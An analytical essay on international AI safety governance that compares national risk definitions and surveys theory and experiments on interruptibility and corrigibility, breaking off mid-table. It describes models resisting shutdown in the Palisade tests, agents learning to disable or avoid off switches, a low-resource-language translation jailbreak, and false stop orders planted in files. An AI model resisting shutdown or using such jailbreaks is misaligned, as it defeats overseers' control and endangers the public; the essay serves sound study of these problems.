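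China's framework, the EU's code and California's law all include the first three risks. The three governments have very different political systems and had no need to copy each other, so this overlap is good evidence of a common core. The GCSP article adds large-scale persuasion and manipulation to make "four risks nobody disputes". The table doesn't support that addition, because the EU's code includes manipulation among its four risks but California's law leaves it out of its definition of catastrophic risk.

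The core is also weaker on the Chinese side than the framework suggests, because the standard that companies must meet in practice does not list any of the three among its 31 risks. This may be partly because the Chinese authorities issued the standard in April 2025, five months before Framework 2.0. TC260 had taken only four months to turn the first framework into a draft plan for new standards. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. But they find that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they doubt this will change.

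India's summaries begin with different concerns. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the Indian government's press office, lists bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency. In a February 2026 document, also published by the Bureau, the government calls for people to keep meaningful control over AI systems "wherever possible" and includes "Innovation over Restraint" among its principles. The African Union's governments endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024 that also puts development first. The dangers it stresses include biased systems, lost jobs and harm to African cultures, which are closer to the risks in the lower half of the table than to those in the upper half.

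Concern about the lower half is not limited to poorer countries. China has some of the world's strongest AI companies, and its framework has the only clear entries on jobs and foreign suppliers. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports the framework's forecast of "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor" and its warning that careless building of data centres uses up electricity, land and water.

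The entry on suppliers also shows that a measure one government takes to protect itself can look like a hazard to another. American officials restrict chip exports to China to protect national security, and Chinese officials can count the resulting shortage as an AI safety risk.

### One word, several meanings

English speakers usually say "safety" when they mean preventing accidents and "security" when they mean preventing deliberate attacks. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. The Chinese committee TC260 used "safety" in the official English title of its first framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The chatbot standard, which TC260 also administers, has "security" in the English title its drafters gave it. Translators at Georgetown University changed this to "safety" in most of their version, because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen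 problems.

Like the Chinese *anquan*, the German *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad* can mean either safety or security, though speakers can still distinguish the two. The ambiguity matters more when governments decide who should attend a meeting and what to publish. Engineers who find a safety fault usually want everyone to know about it, while security officials may want to keep a weakness secret until someone has fixed it, or to exploit it. An agreement to share "*anquan* information" would not specify which approach to follow.

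The word also covers a wider range of dangers than most English speakers would expect. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the aim of Framework 2.0 as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A British or American AI safety researcher would recognise humanity's survival as a safety goal, but might be alarmed to see it listed alongside social stability.

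Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes two senses. In the first, a system stops working according to its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that insults customers is out of control in the first sense, even if its owner can switch it off. The EU's drafters chose a definition close to the second sense, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

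Countries can also disagree for political reasons about what it means to control an AI. Framework 2.0 calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. European regulators could agree to that, but Sheehan and Singer point out that, for China's leaders, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control. If a model refused an official's order to identify dissidents, Chinese leaders might consider it uncontrolled, while European regulators might think it had behaved well.

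The EU and California differ even on which cyberattacks they cover. The EU's drafters include large attacks that a model makes much easier for criminals to carry out. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that the model itself commits with no meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model only for advice and carried out the attack itself, the attack would fit the European description but probably not the Californian one.

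Governments also disagree about which models deserve this attention. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The GCSP article proposes an international band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which starts ten times higher. The EU would normally examine a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a regime built on that band would not cover it. The EU's drafters think the lower figure may soon be out of date, because hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years.

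### Safety in one country, censorship in another

The first group of risks in China's standard is content that violates "socialist core values". This includes inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image and undermining social stability, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. A model can pass only if at least 90 per cent of its sampled answers are free of all 31 risks in the standard.

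The authorities also specify that the test needs at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each kind of political risk or discrimination and at least 20 on each other kind of risk. At least 400 questions must therefore be about socialist values, but none has to be about making a biological weapon.

A model also cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics. The standard calls for at least 500 more questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The authorities want the model to discuss these subjects, as long as what it says is acceptable.

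European regulators would consider some of these answers harmful in themselves. The EU's drafters list freedom of expression and information among the things AI may endanger, so a model that refused to discuss a massacre could be more dangerous by the European test even if it were safer by the Chinese one. But the drafters also list hateful, radicalising and false content as risks, which some Americans would call an invitation to censorship. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told federal officials to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the main American guidance on AI risk.

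Parts of the standard could still be useful abroad. It covers privacy, defamation and nine kinds of discrimination, including discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health. A European or Indian regulator could reuse many of the questions on these topics, but could not safely accept an overall pass, because a model's score combines its treatment of women with its treatment of the Communist Party.

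### The same model in other languages and cultures

Even governments that agree on a danger can get different protection from the same model. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues at Brown University put 520 harmful requests to GPT-4. It gave usable help with about 1 per cent of them in English, but with about 53 per cent when they were translated into Zulu with Google Translate. It gave usable help with 79 per cent in at least one of several languages that have little online text.

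GPT-4 is an old model, and developers have had three years to respond, so those percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models. Later evidence suggests that the gap has not closed. The Network found differences between languages in its 2025 joint test of ten languages. *Governing AI Together* (2026), the Global Network Initiative's summary of a July 2026 meeting in Geneva, reports that models remain "significantly easier to jailbreak" in languages with little training material, but it gives no figures. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI plans to publish a fuller assessment in time for the 2027 summit in Switzerland.

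The Chinese regulators' standard addresses part of this problem by requiring questions in every language that a service supports. But if a company tests ten languages with 200 questions each and calculates one pass rate for all of them, its model could fail every question in Kiswahili, pass everything else and still reach 90 per cent. Calculating a separate pass rate for each language would prevent this, but would require many more questions.

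The Network's testers also concluded that prompts need adapting to local culture. For example, an Indian tester would probably check for caste bias first, but China's list of nine kinds of discrimination doesn't specifically include caste. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that GPT-5 had given the stereotypical answer in about three quarters of 105 fill-in-the-blank sentences about caste. The sample is small and the sentences were designed to elicit stereotypes, so the figure doesn't show how often GPT-5 would do this in ordinary use. Still, a developer that tested only for American prejudices could honestly report a good result on discrimination and sell India a model that associated low-caste people with dirty work.

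### Whether to keep the core narrow

One response to these differences is to agree on the few catastrophic risks and leave everything else to each country. Sundeep Waslekar, who runs the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, wants international thresholds to cover only the four dangers in the GCSP article, without becoming centralised global regulation. The advantage is that China would not have to accept European ideas about free speech, and India could decide for itself how to deal with caste.

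Others answer that this core reflects the worries of rich countries. Speakers at the Geneva meeting argued that safety researchers have concentrated on what frontier models can do and overlooked the conditions in which people use them. They said that in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, public bodies often lack the staff to notice failures, and foreign companies control the computing power and expertise. Other participants wanted international limits based on human rights law, and pointed out that mass surveillance can become unacceptable because of its scale. Of the 180 people present, 70 came from civil society and only 19 from governments, so the meeting is better evidence of what campaigners want than of what governments would agree to.

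Reported harms give the critics some support. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite an OECD monitor that recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60 per cent concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The monitor relies on news reports, so part of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention. The count also gives a wrongly refused loan the same weight as an attack on a power grid.

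The table partly supports the accusation about rich countries. The proposed core matches the Californian and European priorities much better than the Indian ones, and it leaves out jobs and foreign suppliers entirely. But China also listed weapons and loss of control, and the most active promoter of the narrow core works in Mumbai. A pathogen, or a worm spreading through hospital computers, would also do more damage in a country with few doctors and engineers than in California.

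The best reason for keeping to the narrow list is the one behind the universal regime, that no country can protect itself from these dangers alone. That reason is sound, but it also applies to problems the list leaves out. Country C cannot end its dependence on country A's companies by passing a law, and it cannot fix the Kiswahili safeguards of a model it only rents.

Even someone who cares only about catastrophe should want the core to include safeguards in less common languages. A person in London who wants help with a nerve agent can translate the request into Zulu, the method the Brown researchers used, and translate the answer back. If a company's model refuses only in English, Londoners are still in danger too. The critics' demand and their opponents' fear are therefore both reasons to test models in less common languages.

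The narrow core also misses a danger that almost every government recognises. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at the US military academy, reports that plans for testing models cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but finds no apparent plan to measure systematically how leading models respond to a user who asks for help with a terrorist act. Some attacks, such as driving a lorry into a crowd, fall outside those three areas. Governments could add such requests to the tests without interfering in each other's politics if they tested for help with killing civilians and avoided the word "terrorist", which some of them apply to peaceful opponents.

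Governments disagree about how far they should slow automation, but a country that wants to protect its clerks can do so through its own labour law. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, said in People's Daily's *Global AI Governance* (2026) that there is "no single model" of AI governance and that countries are following their own conditions and priorities. That approach seems reasonable for employment. Dependence on foreign suppliers does need an international response, though this is more likely to be a bargain over access than a safety test.

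### A clause to sign and a clause to refuse

Most governments could probably accept the following:

> Each government will ensure, by law or by agreement with its companies, that developers test every frontier model before release. The tests will check, in each language the model supports, whether it gives significant help in making chemical or biological weapons.

The Chinese, European and Californian lists of AI risks all include the danger that a model will help someone make a chemical weapon, and American companies have already promised the White House to monitor their models for it. Because testing would be "by agreement", Washington would not need a new law. A country without developers would have nothing to pay. Negotiators would still have to decide how much help is "significant" and who may see the test results, but Chinese and American chemists could read the same answer from a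 model and mostly agree on whether the recipe would work.

They could not accept this one:

> Each government will ensure that AI models do not produce content that endangers social stability.

Every government wants stability, so a clause against undermining social stability would appeal to many of them, but they would disagree about which answers break it. Suppose a user asks how to organise a national strike and the model explains it clearly. A Chinese tester could fail the answer for undermining social stability, while a European tester could pass it and fail a model that refused to reply. Narrowing the clause to incitement to violence would remove most of what China wanted from it, while keeping it broad would commit European governments to suppressing speech that their own laws protect.

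## What interruptibility is and what has been proved about it

A clause on stopping AI systems should be easier to agree on than one on social stability, because Chinese and European testers can both see whether a machine has stopped. But they cannot easily tell whether its training has given it a reason to avoid being stopped again. Researchers have studied that problem mathematically since at least 2015. Proofs should appeal to governments that distrust each other, since a theorem's truth does not depend on the country where it was proved. However, these theorems hold only under certain conditions, and the training of today's language models meets few of them.

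### How a robot learns to avoid the button

Suppose a warehouse robot can spend a shift sorting boxes indoors, for a reward of 0.6, or carrying boxes in from the yard, for a reward of 1. The reward is a number, and training changes the robot's behaviour in whatever way raises it. The owner sets a higher reward for carrying because that job matters more. But it rains on half the shifts, and when it does, an operator stops the robot in the yard and brings it inside, so it gets no reward. The reward for carrying now averages 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

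*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a version of this example. The operator wanted to keep the robot dry and accidentally changed which job gave it more reward. The robot has no fear of being switched off. If it could reach its own off switch, it might learn the worse behavior of disabling it, because it would then get a reward of 1 on every shift in the yard. It might also learn to provoke stops if operators tended to put it down somewhere with easier boxes.

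*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, one of which tests interruptibility. One tile on a grid has a 50 per cent chance of halting any agent that enters it, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. An agent gets the highest reward by using the button, but the designers want an agent that ignores it.

Newspapers described the 2016 work as Google's "big red button". El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call that description misleading because installing a kill switch is not technically difficult. Operators can already stop any data centre in country B by cutting its power. It is much harder to train a system that does not learn to keep people away from the switch.

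### The 2016 definition

Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as something that briefly takes over the agent's choices. The agent should not learn from it as it would from the weather. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function, *I*, is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the situation. It might be 1 when an operator has pressed the button and 0 otherwise.
- The forced policy is what the agent does during an interruption, such as standing still. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.
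- The limit, *θ*, caps the probability that the agent responds to the interruption.

The agent then follows a mixture of two policies:

> probability of an action = *θI* × (its probability under the forced policy) + (1 − *θI*) × (its probability under the agent's own policy)

If *I* is 1 and *θ* is 0.9, a robot that would otherwise keep working stands still with probability 0.9 and keeps working with probability 0.1.

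The button fails one time in ten because a robot that always stopped at the yard gate would never learn what the boxes outside were worth. Orseau and Armstrong require *θ* to rise towards 1 during training, but it can rise slowly. In one schedule that satisfies their proof, the chance of ignoring the button is a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of steps so far. If the constant is 1, the robot still ignores about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps and 5 per cent after a billion. A designer can choose a smaller constant, which makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. A regulator who knew only the phrase "safely interruptible" would probably not expect either the failures or the trade-off.

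An agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every forced policy, there is some schedule of *θ* rising to 1 under which the agent still learns what would be best without interruptions. More exactly, if all interruptions ended for good at some step, the reward the agent could then expect must approach the maximum any agent could expect from the same position, as that step gets later. The warehouse robot therefore has to learn that the yard yields more reward, however often operators stop it there.

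An agent that does as well as possible given the interruptions can have a reason to avoid them, though this may seem the more natural kind of agent to want. Orseau and Armstrong show this with a small example. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 at every step by a route through a second place, where operators can force it into an action that earns nothing. Each reward counts for half as much as the same reward one step earlier, so staying is worth 1.8 in total. The other route is worth 2 without interruptions, but no more than 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. An agent that maximises its actual reward therefore stays where operators can't interrupt it, without ever disobeying an order to stop.

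### Why one training rule passes and another fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Both keep a table that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After every step, they move one estimate towards the reward just received plus an estimate of future reward. They differ in how they estimate that future reward.

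In the yard, the warehouse robot can carry boxes for a reward of 1 or stand still for a reward of 0. The last column leaves out any discount for later rewards.

| Method | What it uses as the value of the next step | Resulting value of going into the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available | 1 |
| Sarsa | The action the robot actually takes | About 0.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | An action drawn from the robot's own policy | Close to 1 |

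On a rainy shift, the operator forces the robot to stand still. Q-learning uses the value of carrying, since that is the best action available, so the yard keeps its value of 1, which is higher than the value of sorting. Sarsa uses the value of standing still, because that is what the robot did. Under Sarsa, the value of the yard falls to about 0.5 over many shifts, and the robot stays indoors.

Q-learning is "off-policy", which means it can learn about the best behaviour while the agent does something else. Sarsa is "on-policy", which means it learns the value of whatever the agent is doing, including interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by changing its update to use an action that the agent's own policy might have chosen, even if the operator forced a different one.

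These proofs assume that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can reach each one from every other, and that it tries every action in each one infinitely often. Assuming that the agent can always return to an earlier situation is reasonable for a robot that can always come back from the yard, but not for an AI agent that could erase a hospital's only copy of its patient records. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the owner chose the right rewards. Their method removes the bias that interruptions introduce but does not correct any other fault in the reward.

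They also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system must resist shutdown.

Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether every method can be repaired as easily as Sarsa, and they were unsure about policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups policy gradient, a large family of policy-search methods, with Sarsa as not safely interruptible without modification, though sometimes repairable. This complicates applying the theorems to language models, because developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods.

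### When one agent learns from another's stops

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that giving each agent a safe training rule is not enough when several learn together. In their example, Adam and Bob ride in separate self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose some for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car learns to follow closely, because the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose to delays. As a result, Adam is afraid to brake when it snows, even though his brakes still work.

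The 2016 definition does not carry over to this case, because the best behaviour for one car depends on what the other does, and the two may never settle into a stable pattern. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define the property by how the agents learn at each step. They call it dynamic safe interruptibility, and it has two conditions:

1. The agents must still try every combination of actions in every situation infinitely often, even as the limit *θ* rises to 1.
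2. Given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action taken, the probability of each possible new estimate must not depend on *θ*.

The second condition means that a given experience must teach an agent the same thing whether interruptions are rare or constant.

Agents that can see everyone's actions satisfy both conditions if they explore enough and use a suitable rule such as Q-learning. Agents that see only their own actions can fail with the same rule. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, earning 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and picks 0 only when exploring, in 10 per cent of rounds. The first agent then earns a reward for 10 per cent of its 0s. If operators force the second agent to choose 1 in 90 per cent of rounds, that falls to 1 per cent. The first agent cannot see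 the interruptions, so it learns a lower value for 0 solely because the other agent was interrupted.

The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have them all discard the step if so. Discarding data can introduce its own bias, as Orseau and Armstrong had warned, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it does not under their model of interruptions.

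This result matters for cooperation between countries. If purchasing agents built in A negotiate with agents built in C, and both keep learning, A's company cannot make its own agents safely interruptible through good training alone. It also needs to know when C's operators have stopped theirs. An international standard could define that signal, as existing standards define how computers exchange messages. However, the proof applies only to agents that use tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks, which today's language models use, for future work.

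### The off-switch game

The work on interruptions is meant to keep stops from affecting what an agent learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes almost the opposite approach, in which the agent should treat a stop as useful information. The robot in the game tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

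Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to an action being worth +10 and 0.1 to it being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, that person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

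Now suppose the judge is wrong one time in five. The judge then allows a good action 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, less than the 7 the robot gets by ignoring the switch. Ignoring the switch is the better choice whenever the judge's error rate is above about 18 per cent.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it put the chance of harm at 1 per cent instead of 10, it would defer only to a person who erred less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain what people want has reason to wait only if they never err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always wait, and they give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

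A flat error rate also slightly underrates people, who tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which errors become rarer as the stakes rise. If the judge wrongly blocks the good action 20 per cent of the time, the formula implies that the judge lets the much worse action through only about 6 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7.08, so the robot now defers, though by a narrow margin.

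Later proofs have mostly confirmed how much depends on these conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people are imperfect judges, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds that an agent facing an adversary has no incentive to consult an erratic human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes, however, that a robot with too much uncertainty will keep asking and get little done. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites another exception from the original work, in which an agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch and get that information before deciding.

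The judge is the one part of this theory that varies by country. In the four-country case, A's company supplies the model, but the person who can switch it off is a nurse or technician in C. If C's staff have had little training, or the model explains its plans only in English, they will make more mistakes and the model will have less reason to wait for them. C could improve the guarantee by training its staff, without needing anyone's permission.

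### A planner that foresees the button

A safely interruptible agent in the 2016 sense acts as if nobody will ever stop it again. A capable planner may know that this assumption is false. Suppose a robot expects to move 100 boxes if it works all day, but only 50 if an operator stops it at noon. In the time it takes to move one box, it could block the way to the button and then move the other 99, so blocking the button is the better plan. The robot could work this out from a description of the warehouse before anyone had stopped it. Safe Sarsa would not help, because it corrects what an agent learns from interruptions, and this robot has had none.

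The same foresight can also be useful. If an agent knows it will be switched off at 2 a.m. every day, Orseau and Armstrong want it to put its work in order beforehand. They say this may need a completely different solution.

Nate Soares and three colleagues had already described a broader goal in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and it keeps itself correctable as it changes. Soares and his colleagues tried adjusting a system's goals so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of this approach was a robot indifferent between disabling its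 switch and switching itself off. Armstrong co-wrote both *Corrigibility* and the paper on safe interruptibility, so the critics and the theorists overlap.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley sharpened the objection in 2024. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He then proved that an agent will fail if it satisfies six conditions, which Thorstad sets out:

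- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It does not mind moving probability between outcomes it ranks equally.
- It plans by working backwards from its own future choices.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The first five conditions describe an orderly planner, roughly the kind of agent a company wants to sell.

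Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it shows much about real danger. The agent in the theorem has not been asked to stop. If it were, it would learn that someone expects harm, which could lower its estimate of the value of continuing, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cared about people's wishes would also prefer not to tamper with the button after being asked to stop, so the sixth condition would fail. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which would like to eat something off the pavement but drops it when told to.

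This is a good answer to the claim that the theorem makes resistance inevitable, but it is less reassuring to a regulator because it assumes that training has already produced a system that respects people's wishes or trusts their judgment, which is much of what the regulator wants to establish. Thorstad also limits his argument to systems whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, while C's hospitals need the model to stop when a dose is wrong.

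Some arguments that agents would resist shutdown instead count the goals an agent might have. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed in 2023 that an agent was equally likely to learn any goal that fitted its training, and showed that in some new situations most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that real models generalise from experience, so a model trained not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a related argument on the ground that what most possible goals would lead to is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

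Thornley proposes building agents that, unlike most planners, prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent has no reason to extend its running time. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button to postpone shutdown. The agents learned to choose almost at random between longer and shorter runs, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

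Thorstad objects that the property makes agents perform worse. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 1,000. An ordinary agent takes the long run, while an agent that picks each half the time collects about 500 coins on average. A company that sold such a model might lose customers to a competitor that did not, which gives governments a reason to require the property only if they all do.

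### Why a single score is not enough

Both the warehouse robot and Thornley's planner combine everything into a single score, so a large enough reward for the task can outweigh the instruction to stop. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that this problem is general. No single reward function can make an agent meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across environments in which shutting down earns nothing from then on, some disasters still earn a positive reward, and the agent can rewrite its reward to something higher than it could ever earn honestly.

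Nayebi's solution is to score five things separately and rank them: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and finally doing the task. He sets the weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait. He proves that an agent maximising this combination is corrigible in a one-step version of the off-switch game, even when the human makes mistakes. If training only approximates the five scores, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors. The result extends to many steps and to copies the agent makes of itself, under stricter conditions.

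The difficulty then becomes scoring honesty or irreversibility accurately for an agent that works for hours with many tools. Nayebi admits that existing measures work at about the length of a chat. He also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so a system can stop whenever anyone asks and still do more harm than good. A country would therefore need other safety rules besides an interruptibility standard.

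His other impossibility result concerns the copy in country D. Once an outsider has altered an agent, no general procedure can determine, for every possible agent and setting, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves if and only if some computer program eventually finishes. A procedure that could always predict the misbehavior could also predict whether any program would finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this. An inspector could still check a limited number of steps, and so could certify the next thousand steps of a suspicious copy, but not that it would always remain safe.

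### What a regime could use

The theorems give guarantees for particular training methods under stated conditions. The guarantees don't depend on which country hosts the data centre, but changing the method can remove them, as switching from Q-learning to Sarsa does. Language-model training is far from meeting most of the conditions.

| What the proofs need | Language-model training today |
|---|---|
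| A finite table of situations, with every action tried endlessly | Neural networks, which will never see most possible conversations |
| Updates that leave out the effect of interruptions | Often policy-gradient methods, which need at least a repair |
| A signal when any other agent is stopped | Rival companies would have to agree on one |
| Real uncertainty about what people want, and a reliable judge | No dependable way to set the uncertainty; the judge varies by user |
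| Separate, ranked scores for safety and the task | Common methods that merge them into one learned score, according to Nayebi |

Language models also learn to predict enormous amounts of text before any reward is involved. That text describes off switches and why a machine might avoid them, so a model can learn about interruption without being interrupted. This makes the critics' planner more relevant to current systems than the warehouse robot.

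Governments could still write some of the theory into a standard. They could require developers to record every interruption during reinforcement learning, show how they kept interruptions from changing the rewards, and score obedience separately from success at the task. They could also require companies whose agents learn together to exchange a stop signal. A regulator in A could use training records to check compliance under any political system, and C and A wouldn't have to agree on anything beyond stopping. But a developer could meet all these requirements and still produce a model that avoids being stopped, because nobody has proved that these measures work for large neural networks. C would still have to test the finished model to find out whether it stops.

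## Whether a system trained abroad can be relied on to stop

Before C can test whether a finished model stops, it has to decide what stopping means. Governments use phrases such as "interruption" and "human control" for three separate things:

- a model's learned disposition, meaning its tendency to accept a stop or to avoid one
- a stop mechanism, which halts the running copies from outside, whatever the model has learned
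- a government's legal power to order somebody to use that mechanism

Interruptibility is a model's disposition to stop when told to. Suppose an agent that schedules operations in one of C's hospitals starts cancelling them, and a nurse types an order to stop. Whether the agent obeys depends on this disposition. If it carries on, the hospital's engineer can use a stop mechanism, such as cutting the agent's connection. If forty hospitals have the same problem, C's health ministry may need the legal power to make all of them disconnect.

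### Who can stop what

| Country | Can anyone there change the model's disposition? | What can people there switch off? | Whom can the government order to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, home of the developer | Yes, the company can retrain the model | Access for every customer in the world | The company, wherever its computers are |
| B, home of the data centre | No | The power to the building | The owner of the data centre |
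| C, home of the users | No | Their own connections to the model | Hospitals and banks, and the company if it wants to keep selling there |
| D, home of the copy | Yes, whoever holds the copy can retrain it, for better or worse | The servers with the copy, if officials can find them | Whoever runs the servers, if D has a law |

B could stop the training by cutting the power, but it has less control once the model is finished, because the company can then serve C's hospitals from a data centre elsewhere.

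A has the most control because the model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers the company owns or rents and answers customers over the internet. An agent built on a hosted model needs a new answer before each step, so it stops if the company stops answering. But programs the agent has already started on a hospital's computers may keep running, and somebody in C would have to find them.

A system's disposition to stop matters even when people can cut its connection, because an agent can cancel a month of operations while the engineer is still driving to work. The mechanism for cutting the connection can also fail, as the containment of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

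### The Palisade experiments

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, ran the best-known tests of this disposition in 2025. As Thorstad describes them, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

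The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67 per cent, and stating that the instruction took priority over "literally any other" lowered it to 2 per cent.

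Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no indication that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also points out that nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, that this was one study of one task, and that the persistent cases came largely from one of the thirteen models.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested whether the models had simply misunderstood. They ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when the researchers did not mention shutdown in its instructions, and in 84 per cent when they told it to comply. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown came before the maths, and how to carry it out, Gemini, o3 and the smaller o4-mini complied every time. All three still complied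 when the researchers told them a newer model would replace them, which would be odd if they had a strong drive to survive. Gemini also often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle.

Palisade's researchers accept that the models were mostly trying to complete the task, and deny ever claiming that the models had a survival drive. They reply that anyone can find wording that removes a behaviour once they know about it, but that predicting where the behaviour will appear next is much harder.

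Why the agent resists makes little difference to the nurse in C while it is cancelling operations, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If models resist only because their instructions are unclear, developers can add a clear sentence to every product about which instruction takes priority. If training has given a model a goal of its own, that sentence may not be enough. The DeepMind results support the first explanation for the models tested, but a fairly plain instruction to comply still failed about one time in six, so C's hospitals should not have to find the right wording themselves.

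### Seven models from two countries

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) compared newer models from the United States and China. They cut off recordings of AI agents at work, inserted an order to stop, and recorded what the model did next. The recordings covered repairs to public software, tasks on a computer's command line, and sessions in which real software developers worked with an AI. They tested seven models on 50 recordings of each kind, using every combination of six kinds of stop order and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests.

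The models could also check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator. Without one, an agent may be right to ignore an order, since it could have come from a stranger. Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, with 300 responses per model on each kind of benchmark task. They also tested whether the models would stop when they shouldn't, by hiding 32 false stop orders per model in files and other data that the agent had to read.

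| Model | Developer's country | Did not stop: software repairs (%) | Did not stop: command line (%) | Did not stop: developer sessions (%) | Did not stop: command line, no signature check (%) | False orders obeyed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
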